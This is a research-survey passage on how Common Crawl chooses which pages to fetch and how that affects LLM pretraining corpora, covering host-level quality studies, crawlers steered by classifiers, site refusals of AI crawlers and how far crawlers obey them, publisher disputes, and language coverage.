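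Common Crawl's tendency to take only a few pages from a site is older than its use of harmonic centrality. Stolz and Hepp (2015), in *Towards Crawling the Web for Structured Data*, studied the crawl of December 2014, when the crawler still relied on donated addresses. They took a random sample of 100 sites that marked up product offers in their HTML, found sitemaps for 68 of them, and checked the product pages of 61. These are some of the results:

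| Site | Addresses in its sitemap | Addresses in the crawl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A florist | 424 | 1 |
| A waterbed shop | 315 | 27 |
| A box supplier | 66 | 2 |
| A hotel | 63 | 9,996 |

On average, the sitemaps led to about 739 product pages per site, while the crawl contained about 21. The crawler tended to stop after taking a few pages at each level of a site's folders. It reached some pages deep in the folders, although Stolz and Hepp had expected it to miss them.

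On the hotel's site, the crawler failed in the opposite way. It used a large budget on pages that probably had very little text, because the events calendar accounted for 9,950 of the 9,996 addresses.

The sample was small, a few large shops raise the averages, and the researchers collected the sitemaps six months after the crawl, so some of the products may not have existed in December 2014. But those problems don't easily explain a gap of more than thirty times.

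Product pages may not matter much to a language model. In a 2012 mailing-list message, Hepp called Common Crawl's selection of pages a dead end for extracting product data, but said it might be fine for linguistics or for training machine-learning systems. Until much later, nobody measured on a large scale whether it was fine for pretraining.

### Does Common Crawl fetch more from better hosts?

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), who works for Common Crawl, compared Common Crawl's choices with the scores that corpus builders' quality classifiers give pages. "Quality" here means only a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining.

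The study's main sample, from the crawl of February and March 2024, contained 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts, with at least three documents from each. Ten classifiers scored every document. Six predict general usefulness, and the other four detect content about science, education, technology or medicine.

Ostendorff first asked how much a page's score depends on its host. The statistic for this divides the variance between hosts by the total variance:

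share between hosts = variance between hosts / (variance between hosts + variance within hosts)

The share of variance between hosts would be 1 if all pages on each host had the same score, and 0 if every host had the same average score. For DCLM, a widely used open classifier, the variance in a smaller sample was 0.0596 between hosts and 0.0461 within them, so the share was 0.0596 / 0.1057, or 56%. In the main sample, the share ranged from 43% to 62% across the ten classifiers. About half of the variation in scores is therefore between hosts, so a crawler could gain a lot by fetching more pages from hosts with high average scores.

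Common Crawl doesn't tend to cover hosts with better pages more fully. For each of the 5.65 million hosts in the full-crawl comparison, Ostendorff measured the share of known addresses that CCBot had fetched and the share of fetched pages that passed GneissWeb, a strict filter from IBM. The rank correlation between the two was -0.08, where 1 would mean that hosts with better pages always had fuller coverage and 0 would mean no tendency either way.

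The near-zero correlation is not very surprising, because CCBot had fetched nearly all the known pages of most hosts, so their coverage varied little. The figures for the least-crawled hosts are more informative. On the median host in that group, 20% of the fetched pages passed the filter, compared with 4% on the median host with almost full coverage.

The correlation stayed between -0.06 and -0.15 in six crawls from 2021 to 2024, and it was also close to zero with each of the other classifiers. Ostendorff doesn't treat this as a fault, because Common Crawl set out to provide a broad sample of the web for many kinds of research.

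### The 58 million missing pages

Ostendorff estimates that the 2024 crawl left 58 million high-scoring pages unfetched at addresses Common Crawl already knew. The estimate applies the pass rate of each host's fetched pages to its unfetched addresses. For example, if CCBot fetched 2,000 of a regional newspaper's 10,000 known addresses and 600 of those pages passed the filter, the pass rate is 30%. The other 8,000 addresses should then contain about 2,400 pages that would pass.

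This assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, which nobody has checked. They could be better or worse. A newspaper's most-linked pages include its home page and section fronts, so the skipped pages might be mostly articles, which would score better. On a site like the hotel's, the skipped pages might be thousands more empty calendar pages.

Half of the estimated loss was on hosts where CCBot had fetched less than 20% of the known addresses. Hosts that Ostendorff calls "hidden gems", which had below-median coverage and a pass rate in the top tenth, accounted for 62% of the loss. There were 369,534 of them, or 6.5% of all hosts. Some of this concentration follows from the method, which multiplies the number of unfetched pages by the pass rate and so gives the largest estimates for hosts where both are high. The pass rate is also unreliable for hosts with very few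 fetched pages. If a host had only two fetched pages and both passed, its pass rate would be 100%.

National and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories stand out among the hosts with the missing pages. Encyclopedias and dictionaries hardly appear, because Common Crawl already covers the main ones well. These categories come from a keyword search that left about 80% of the material uncategorised, so the list is far from complete. The .uk domain accounted for 23% of the estimated loss but only 6.1% of the hosts, and CCBot had fetched only 34% of the known addresses on the median .uk host.

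Besides tight budgets, robots.txt rules may keep some known pages out of the crawl. Many publishers disallow CCBot in their robots.txt files, and an address on such a site can stay in the database without ever being fetched. Ostendorff's estimate doesn't separate these pages from those CCBot was allowed to fetch. If these rules explain much of the British shortfall, a larger budget for those hosts would recover fewer than 58 million pages.

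The estimated 58 million missing pages are few compared with the 2 to 3 billion addresses in a typical crawl, but corpus builders often discard over 90% of a crawl, according to *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025). If a builder kept a tenth of 2.5 billion pages, another 58 million would increase the corpus by almost a quarter. Ostendorff puts the loss at 58 billion tokens, at about 1,000 tokens per page. Multiplying that by Common Crawl's 100 or so crawls gives about 6 trillion, but the true total is probably much lower, because the same page may be missing from many crawls, or missing from one and present in the next.

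### Are low-ranked pages junk?

Ostendorff also tested, in effect, the director's argument for stopping at 3 billion pages by simulating a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the documents in the sample and took hosts in a set order. Ordering hosts by harmonic centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as a random order, depending on the classifier. An ideal crawler that already knew each host's pass rate would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

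The evidence supports the director's point, but only weakly. Most classifiers give slightly higher scores to central hosts, but the strongest correlation was only 0.21, so many good pages are on obscure hosts and famous hosts still have many poor ones. The sample also contains only pages that Common Crawl had chosen to fetch, so it can't be used to estimate how much junk a crawl ten times as large would find further down the ranking.

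Central hosts scored worse than random ones on DCLM. Language explains part of this. Although DCLM was trained on English examples, it gave the median non-English host a score of 0.29 and the median English host 0.0005. Centrality also varies with language, and when Ostendorff looked only at English hosts, the correlation between DCLM's scores and centrality changed from slightly negative to slightly positive.

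Centrality ordering had a clearer effect on variety. It chose hosts from 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .org), compared with 422 for a random order. Baack had argued from interviews with Common Crawl's staff that automatically ranking sites by links makes those from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. The simulation supports that concern, although a count of domain endings is weak evidence of which communities are left out.

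### What models learn from obscure hosts

Classifier scores are a stand-in for what a model learns, and training models on central and obscure hosts separately is a more direct test. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, did this with text that Common Crawl had already fetched. They scored hosts mainly by betweenness, which counts how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each and tested them on 23 tasks. The table gives average accuracy for three types of task:

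| Hosts that supplied the text | Science and facts | Symbolic reasoning | Comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 34.2% | 19.0% | 37.9% |
| Central only | 33.9% | 19.9% | 37.1% |
| Peripheral only | 35.4% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Half central, half peripheral | 35.4% | 21.4% | 39.4% |

Text from peripheral hosts, but not central ones, helped with factual knowledge, possibly because small sites hold specialised information that large ones lack. Among the selections based on host centrality, the even mixture did best overall, averaging 41.4% on all 23 tasks against 39.8% for random selection. Choosing pages with the DCLM classifier raised the average to 42.3%, and combining the classifier with the mixture raised it to 43.8%.

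These differences are small, and for models with about 400 million parameters the best mixture beat random selection by only 0.1 percentage points. Common Crawl also uses a different measure from betweenness. The result is a reason to suspect that a crawl tilted towards central hosts loses some factual knowledge, but it doesn't show how much. The peripheral hosts in the experiment were all in the archive, so the experiment didn't test the effect of leaving out hosts that Common Crawl never visits.

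### Sampling a host before crawling it

If pages on the same host tend to have similar scores, a crawler can fetch a few, score them, and use the result to decide how many more to take. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k pages, where r is the share of variance between hosts:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.5, one page gives a reliability of 0.50, three give 0.75, five give 0.83 and twenty give 0.95, so most of the benefit comes from the first few pages. Ostendorff found the same pattern in practice. The pass rate in a three-page sample correlated at 0.53 with the pass rate of the host's remaining pages, and using five pages raised this only to 0.57.

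In a simulation, a crawler fetched three pages from each host and then crawled the best-scoring hosts in full. On small budgets, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as a crawler that went equally deep on every host. The advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew, because choosing hosts well matters less when a crawler can fetch nearly everything. Going deeper on hosts with high harmonic centrality was hardly better than going equally deep on all hosts.

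Nobody has tried this in a live crawl. The simulation used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and it left out hosts with only a few documents, so three pages may not be enough to judge an arbitrary site. On the museum's site, the first three might be the home page, the opening hours and a contact form, and the crawler would stop before it found the history of the harbour. A host with poor pages may also link to good ones elsewhere, and the simulation did not count the value of finding them.

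### Letting a classifier steer the crawl

Craw4LLM, the system that Yu and colleagues built, scores every page instead of sampling each host. It works as follows:

1. The crawler fetches a set of starting pages and collects their links.
2. It fetches each newly found page and scores it with the DCLM classifier.
3. It adds the highest-scoring pages to the corpus and follows their links.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the corpus is large enough.

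The method relies on good pages linking to other good pages, which they did to some extent in the data. Yu and colleagues simulated it on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index, starting from 10,000 random pages. They compared it with a crawler that preferred pages with many incoming links and with one that chose at random. For each method they trained a model with 411 million parameters on 20 million pages. The table gives its benchmark score as a percentage of the score for a model trained on pages from the top-rated tenth of the whole collection:

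| How the crawler chose pages | Crawl 20 million and use them all | Crawl 40 million and keep the best 20 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most incoming links | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| At random | 78.1% | 87.7% |
| By classifier score | 95.3% | Not reported |

Preferring well-linked pages worked worse than choosing pages at random. Differences between languages can't be the main reason, since all the pages were in English. Perhaps the most-linked pages are often home pages, contact pages and terms of use, because every other page on a site links to them. The link-based crawler counted incoming links to each page, so the result doesn't apply directly to Common Crawl's domain ranks.

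Yu and colleagues estimate that the link-based crawler would have to collect 96 million pages to match Craw4LLM's 20 million, which gives their headline figure of 21%. But Craw4LLM has to fetch a page to score it, and it fetches many pages that it doesn't keep. Counting those, it needed 48% as many pages as the link-based crawler, so the real saving is about half. The simulation also left out the waiting times and return visits of a real crawl.

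### What a classifier would leave out

Using classifier scores to steer a crawl is riskier than using them to filter it afterwards, because filtering leaves the rejected pages in the archive. Ostendorff warns that putting more of the crawl budget into high-scoring hosts could reduce the share of languages, regions and types of content that the classifiers score badly, and that CCBot would then never collect those pages. A site in a small language might get only three visits because a classifier trained on English couldn't score it reliably.

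The choice of classifier would also matter a great deal. DCLM and the general quality classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron project often disagree, with a correlation of -0.46 between their scores for the same pages. Crawlers steered by these two classifiers would therefore collect very different parts of the web. That may be acceptable for a company collecting data for its own model, because it can switch classifiers and crawl again. The risk is larger for Common Crawl, because researchers who study hate speech, minority languages or the web itself depend on the same archive.

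Ostendorff suggests setting aside part of the budget for broad exploration and monitoring the crawl's coverage of languages and content types, but hasn't tested how large that part should be. Baack would rather give people more say in which sites matter, for example through crowdsourcing. A local librarian could then nominate the harbour museum even if its score is low.

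## Do sites that refuse AI crawlers differ from those that admit them?

Many site owners refuse Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, so a larger budget wouldn't fill every gap in its archive. Refusals have spread quickly since 2023, and the sites that refuse are not typical of the web. News outlets with a good record for accuracy refuse AI crawlers several times as often as misinformation sites do, so refusals could change the mix of text in a training corpus.

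### Requests, blocks and terms

A site can ask crawlers to stay away in its robots.txt file, turn them away when they arrive, or forbid the use of its text in its terms of service. These forms of refusal affect a crawl differently:

| Form of refusal | Who usually sets it | What happens when CCBot comes | How an outsider can detect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots.txt rule | Site owner or hosting company | It reads the rule and leaves | Read the file |
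| Active blocking | Server, firewall or delivery network | It gets an error or a bot check | Request pages under different crawlers' names |
| Terms of service | Site owner | It fetches the page as usual | Read the terms |

Active blocking is easy to overlook. Suppose the harbour museum's robots.txt admits everyone, but its hosting company rejects any program that identifies itself as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. Anyone who read only the file would count the museum as open. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that the hosting company Weebly blocks ClaudeBot in this way.

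Liu and colleagues also tested the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024. They visited each site as an ordinary Chrome browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 1,433 sites blocked the crawlers, and only 35 of those also named both crawlers in robots.txt. The number of sites blocking the crawlers is probably higher, because another 1,487 sites blocked the test browser under every name.

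Blocking crawlers can't completely replace robots.txt. Googlebot collects pages for search and for AI training, so a site that blocks it may disappear from search results. To refuse only AI training, a site has to name "Google-Extended" in robots.txt. No crawler uses that name, but Google treats the rule as an opt-out. Newer signals, such as a "noai" tag in a page's HTML, are still rare.

Terms of service restrict far more text than robots.txt does. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of Google's C4 corpus came from sites that restricted collection. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, the share was 5% when only robots.txt counted and 45% when terms of service counted too. All of this text was already in C4, so neither figure measures missing text. Crawlers don't interpret terms of service, so the 45% figure is better evidence of what site owners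 want, and of developers' legal risk, than of what future crawls will lack.

Publishers have since made their terms more specific. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes terms that allow crawling only for search. The publishers plan to bill AI companies for crawling for any other purpose, and to sue those that don't pay.

### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Two teams have used their own sites to test whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt. Liu and colleagues set up two small websites that refused AI crawlers, one by a general rule and the other by naming each crawler, and recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, used a busy site at Duke University and changed its robots.txt every two weeks. The final version closed the whole site to all but eight bots. Any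 other crawler that obeyed it would request only robots.txt, so the researchers measured the share of each crawler's requests that went to that file.

| Crawler | Operator | Obedient requests in Kim and colleagues' test | Result in Liu and colleagues' test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | No result | Obeyed |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | Obeyed |
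| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% | Obeyed |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% | Did not visit |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% | Read the file and ignored it |

The disagreement over Applebot may arise because some scrapers falsely identify themselves as reputable crawlers. Kim and colleagues grouped requests by the name each program gave. Liu and colleagues also checked the requests' IP addresses.

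GPTBot complied much less often with a milder rule, which left one folder of the Duke site open and closed the rest. Only about 31% of its requests obeyed that rule. Across all types of bot, average compliance was 62% with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31% with the one-folder rule and 26% with the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. That may be right, but the 62% overstates obedience because some bots were already slow enough to meet the 30-second rule.

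Programs that fetch pages for chatbot users obey robots.txt less reliably. Liu and colleagues tested 23 outside services that apps in ChatGPT's store relied on to read web pages, and only one reliably checked and obeyed robots.txt. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* cites a TollBit report that found 30% of AI bots' fetches in the last quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt. TollBit helps publishers charge AI firms for access, so it benefits if publishers worry about violations. Its figure also covers every kind of AI bot, not just those that fetch pages for chatbot users.

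CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, is the one whose behaviour matters most for open corpora, and it obeyed robots.txt. Refusing it there therefore keeps a site's new pages out of any corpus built only from Common Crawl, though ByteDance may still have them.

### Which sites refuse?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files in September 2025 from the million most visited sites, which account for 95% of page loads in Google Chrome. Of these sites, 10.6% refused GPTBot entirely and 9.5% refused CCBot. About 4% refused even Googlebot, so some of the sites that refuse AI crawlers probably refuse crawlers in general.

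Popular sites refuse AI crawlers more often. In the top thousand, 25.2% of sites refused GPTBot, compared with 13.4% in the top 100,000. Refusal rates also varied by subject. They were more than 14% for news and politics sites, 9.0% for education sites and 4.0% for shops.

These differences make commercial sense, since newspapers sell their text, while shops may gain customers if chatbots can describe their products. Liu and colleagues found 79 popular sites that explicitly allowed GPTBot. Some had licensing deals with OpenAI, but the list also included shops and well-known right-wing misinformation sites. The researchers suggest that the operators of the misinformation sites may want language models to spread their claims.

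A site may admit AI crawlers without its owner having decided to. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, 75% of those who then understood it said they would be likely to use it. Yet few artists' websites refuse AI crawlers. Of the more than 1,100 that the researchers examined, most were on hosting services that don't let users edit robots.txt. Squarespace offers a switch for refusing AI crawlers, but only 17% of the 293 artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. Every site hosted by Carbonmade refused AI crawlers because Carbonmade had made that the default.

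### Reliable and unreliable news

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also collected robots.txt files from 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an organisation that grades outlets for accuracy and political bias. Overall, 34.2% of them refused GPTBot, but the rates varied enormously with the ratings:

| MBFC's rating of the outlet | Share refusing GPTBot |
| --- | --- |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
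| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The ratings for accuracy and for politics probably overlap a good deal, so the table shouldn't be read as two separate findings.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found a similar gap. They used MBFC's ratings to choose 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, and checked each site's robots.txt file for 63 names of AI crawlers and related services. The reputable group includes only outlets near the political centre with high accuracy ratings, so accurate but strongly partisan outlets are in neither group.

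Of the 3,179 reputable sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% completely refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the 493 misinformation sites with a valid file. Many misinformation sites have no valid file, and among all working sites the shares fall to about 58% and 7%.

The gap is recent. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites refused an AI crawler. By January 2024 it was 50%, and by May 2025 nearly 60%. Misinformation sites went from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period. The figures for CCBot alone are more relevant to open corpora:

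| Date | Reputable sites refusing CCBot | Misinformation sites refusing CCBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |

### Is it just popularity?

Reputable sites tend to be more popular, and popular sites refuse more often, so popularity might explain why reputable sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. To check this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity of the 1,908 reputable sites and 45 misinformation sites that refused an AI crawler. The two groups had similar patterns among roughly the web's 10,000 most popular sites but diverged among less popular sites. The researchers conclude that popularity alone doesn't determine whether a site refuses.

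That conclusion is plausible, but the check is fairly weak. A better one would compare refusal rates among reputable and misinformation sites of the same rank. The researchers could reach 14 of the misinformation sites in the top 10,000, and four of them (29%) refused at least one AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites as a whole, so popularity may well explain part of the gap, though 14 sites are too few to show how much. The researchers also list an organisation's size and how it earns money as possible causes that they haven't separated.

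Active blocking complicates the picture further. The same team requested the home pages of about 2,900 reputable and 570 misinformation sites under the names of two Anthropic crawlers:

| Crawler's name | Reputable sites that blocked it | Misinformation sites that blocked it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Both | 16.9% | 9.8% |

The gap disappears for ClaudeBot. Of the reputable sites that blocked both names, 47% also refused both in robots.txt, while only one of the 56 misinformation sites did. This may be because hosting companies and security services do much of the blocking for misinformation sites, perhaps without the owners' knowledge. Robots.txt files therefore make misinformation sites look more open than they are, at least to ClaudeBot. The researchers didn't run this test with CCBot's name.

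Both studies also rely on MBFC's ratings, so they confirm each other less strongly than two studies with independent ratings would. The ratings are human judgements, and MBFC mainly covers English-language outlets. If it tends to rate large, well-funded newspapers higher, the gap in refusals will partly reflect money and staff.

In one comparison, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoid MBFC by using an earlier study that matched half a million Twitter accounts to US voter records and scored each web domain by the party registration of the people who shared its links. Among about 15,200 scored domains, 18.5% of those with a politically balanced audience refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared mostly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mostly by Republicans. As with MBFC, balanced sites refused more often, but this measure shows no large difference between left and right. In September 2022,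 before refusing AI crawlers became common, balanced and partisan domains refused CCBot at almost the same rate (2.6% and 3.0%).

### Did the training data change?

Refusals don't necessarily make a crawl smaller. Common Crawl knows of more addresses than it can fetch, so when one site refuses, its crawler, CCBot, can fetch pages from other sites instead. Common Crawl reported 2.29 billion pages for November 2025 and 2.16 billion for October 2026, about 6% fewer. Any effect is more likely to be on which sites supply the text.

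Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for such an effect in FineWeb, Hugging Face's filtered English corpus, by comparing its first release of Common Crawl data from 2020 with one from 2025. Each contains more than 170 billion tokens. The share of tokens from outlets that MBFC rates high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, or from about 780 million to about 440 million per 170 billion tokens.

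Refusals could produce a drop of about that size. By May 2025, 48% of reputable sites refused CCBot, and if those sites had previously supplied a typical amount of text each, losing them would have cut the share roughly in half. This is only a rough consistency check, because the comparison starts in 2020, three years before most of the refusals. Paywalls, newspaper closures or changes in how Common Crawl chooses pages could also have reduced the share. A stronger test would be to follow individual outlets and see whether those that refused lost more text than those that didn't. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report no such test and say they don't infer causation from the rise in partisan text.

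The size of that rise is hard to pin down, because their paper gives three sets of figures:

| Part of the paper | Type of source | Change in its share of FineWeb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results for news outlets | Strongly right-wing | 19.3% to 24.8%, up 29% |
| Results for news outlets | Strongly left-wing | 18.9% to 22.4%, up 19% |
| Results for audiences | Domains with a partisan audience, left or right | 27.7% to 31.0%, up 12% |
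| Discussion | Left-wing domains | Up 55%, no shares given |
| Discussion | Right-wing domains | Up 44%, no shares given |

The first three rows compare 2020 with 2025, while the discussion compares the periods before and after 2023. That might account for some of the difference, but nothing in the results section supports increases as large as 44% or 55%. The increase from 27.7% to 31.0% is the safest to use because it has a stated measure and period.

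Even this figure lacks a clear denominator. It is more likely a share of the text from domains that have an audience score than of all the text in FineWeb. It is hardly plausible that sites with partisan audiences supply nearly a third of the filtered English web.

The paper calls these domains "hyperpartisan" based on a score that depends on who shares their links, but a site can have a one-sided audience without publishing propaganda. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched for pairs of words that appear together unusually often in text from these domains. On the left they found "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency. On the right they found "Jesus" with "God" and "Donald" with "Trump". Universities and churches may therefore supply some of the extra text.

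Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no sign that educational quality had fallen. They took 10,000 passages from every FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them from 0 to 5 with the model that Hugging Face uses to select educational text. Passages scoring at least 3 made up 8.3% of the tokens on average before 2022 and 9.7% since then. Either the sites that refused crawlers were not much more educational than the rest, or other sites made up for their loss. But the score measures how useful a passage would be for teaching, not whether a news report is accurate. A corpus could gain tutorials and lose investigative journalism without the score falling. The test also covers only English.

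### Refusal by default

Most of these measurements end in 2025, and refusal has since become more automatic. Cloudflare, a network that delivers many websites' pages to visitors, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new domains in July 2025 (Tobitt, 2025, *UK and US publishers back move to block AI scrapers by default*). The block had previously been optional, and in October 2024 Liu and colleagues found it switched on at only 5.7% of the 1,875 Cloudflare sites in the top 10,000 whose setting they could determine.

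Cloudflare serves nearly 20% of the internet, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, so its defaults could matter more than any publisher's decisions. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare announced further changes for 15 September 2026. Unless they opted out, customers who block AI training would also block crawlers that combine training with search, including Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot. Sites that depend on Google for visitors have a strong reason to opt out, so the announcement alone doesn't show how many now block Googlebot.

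Large publishers have moved from blocking listed bots to blocking all bots except those they approve. *The Atlantic* did this in late 2025 and People Inc., a magazine publisher, in early 2026. Reuters and *Time* followed in May 2026, as Digiday reports. *Time* now admits about 70 bots. When People Inc. switched, the number of bot names it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. Reuters relies mainly on robots.txt, though its managers know many bots ignore it. They say they want to make scraping harder and get AI companies to negotiate.

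Liu and colleagues counted a site as refusing an AI crawler only if its robots.txt named that crawler. This was reasonable when under 2% of popular sites had a general ban, but the method could now miss sites that refuse every crawler except a few approved ones.

Defaults may also narrow the gap in blocking between reliable and unreliable sites. A publisher writes a rule against AI crawlers only if it cares about them, but a default applies to careful newspapers and conspiracy sites alike. Reliable and unreliable sites actively block ClaudeBot at similar rates, which fits this idea. No newer study seems to have tested it.

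### The dispute over the archive

Publishers have also begun to object to Common Crawl holding text it has already collected. Common Crawl (2025) published a list of every legal opt-out request it had received, partly because many users of its data didn't know about these requests. One request, from the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, covers more than 900 news websites.

In April 2026, the same association sent Common Crawl a letter on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The association asked Common Crawl to remove articles and to change its terms to ban the use of its archive for AI, according to News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*. Such a ban would affect every developer who builds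 on the archive, including university groups.

The trade body Digital Content Next went further in a June letter, arguing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", which would mean that Common Crawl needs permission before it copies an article (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). The group also accuses Common Crawl of telling some publishers that it was complying with their requests, then saying much later that the technical costs had prevented it from doing so. The group's lawyers are considering whether such statements amount to misrepresentation.

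Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment on the letter. That week he told a Common Crawl forum that the organisation was helping to develop standards for sites to state their preferences about AI. Such standards would still leave it to publishers to object, and Digital Content Next disputes that this burden should be theirs. Skrenta gave a fuller defence in November 2025, when he said that Common Crawl responds promptly to removal requests but had never claimed that removal was instant or complete. Neither side seems to have sued the other so far.

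### What a refusal leaves in place

The dispute matters to developers because, as Southern points out, a new robots.txt rule stops later collection but leaves the archived copies in place. Suppose a newspaper has refused CCBot since January 2024. What a corpus contains then depends on which crawls its builder uses:

| Crawls used for the corpus | The newspaper's articles from 2021 | The newspaper's articles from 2025 |
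| --- | --- | --- |
| One crawl from 2022 | Some, if CCBot fetched them | None, not yet written |
| One crawl from 2025 | None | None |
| Every crawl up to 2025 | Some, if CCBot fetched them | None |

A corpus that combines many years of crawls therefore includes the newspaper's reporting only from before the refusal, and the amount of missing reporting grows each year the refusal lasts.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 25,000 addresses per release from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, keeping to domains among the million most visited. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 refused to let CCBot fetch those same pages. To respect the newer rules, a dataset builder would have to remove that text.

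## Which languages and kinds of knowledge are thin in crawled text?

Common Crawl is much like the most visited part of the web in language and subject. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took a random sample of one billion tokens from the September 2025 crawl and compared the pages it came from with the million most visited sites in Chrome. The two clear differences were that Common Crawl had less adult content and more German.

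So crawling doesn't seem to distort the visited web very much, but this comparison can't show what both collections lack. If a language has almost no websites, its share is near zero in both, so they agree. The subject labels also describe whole sites, so a journal publisher counts the same whether CCBot saved its articles or only its abstracts.

Popular sites are also an unusual sample of the web. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from the online-language observatory OBDILCI, estimates that 33.7% of the million most visited sites have more than one language, against about 15% of all sites. Chrome's list contains abnormally few Chinese pages because few people in China use Chrome, so comparing Common Crawl with it might not reveal a shortage of Chinese text.

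### Pages and speakers

Speaker numbers are a better yardstick for languages because they don't depend on what is already online. Common Crawl runs Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2) on its HTML pages and publishes the share of pages by main language. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) quotes Common Crawl's July 2026 shares as 40.6% for English, 1.3% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic.

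*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives slightly different page shares, along with each language's share of the world's speakers. The last column here divides the first share by the second:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
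| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Per speaker, German has about 20 times as many pages as Arabic. The speaker figures must include second-language speakers, since 18.5% of the world is about 1.5 billion people. Counting them may explain part of the gap, because someone who speaks both Arabic and English can choose to write in English.

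CCBot doesn't seem to be the main cause of the Arabic shortage. Mortazavi and colleagues report that W3Techs, a survey that counts websites instead of pages, put Arabic at 0.6% of websites in the same month. If CCBot were skipping Arabic sites, W3Techs should have found noticeably more of them, unless it misses the same ones.

Filtering doesn't seem to be the main cause either. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, says that Standard Arabic makes up 1.26% of the documents in FineWeb-2, Hugging Face's filtered corpus for languages other than English. In the table above, Arabic's share of the non-English pages is 0.7 / 57.9, or 1.2%. The two figures come from different crawls, and FineWeb-2 counts Arabic dialects separately, but they suggest that its filters removed a similar proportion of Arabic and other non-English text.

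Common Crawl writes that its data "has always been biased towards English content". English is clearly overrepresented relative to its share of the world's speakers, but less clearly so relative to the web, because W3Techs finds English on 49.6% of websites, a larger share than English has of Common Crawl's pages.

### Languages the detector can't name

For small languages, the published shares are much less informative. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, sorted 6,420 languages by number of speakers and by vitality. An "institutional" language is one that schools, governments or the media use, while a "stable" one lives mainly in homes and communities. With data from late 2021, they counted how many languages of each type appeared in Common Crawl's statistics and how many had a Wikipedia. These are the main types:

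| Type of language | Number of languages | In Common Crawl's statistics | With a Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, institutional | 217 | 100 (46%) | 145 (67%) |
| Mid-sized, institutional | 208 | 19 (9%) | 46 (22%) |
| Large, stable | 133 | 4 (3%) | 24 (18%) |
| Mid-sized, stable | 1,700 | 2 (0.1%) | 25 (1.5%) |
| Small, stable | 1,168 | 0 | 3 (0.3%) |
| Small, endangered | 2,162 | 4 (0.2%) | 18 (0.8%) |

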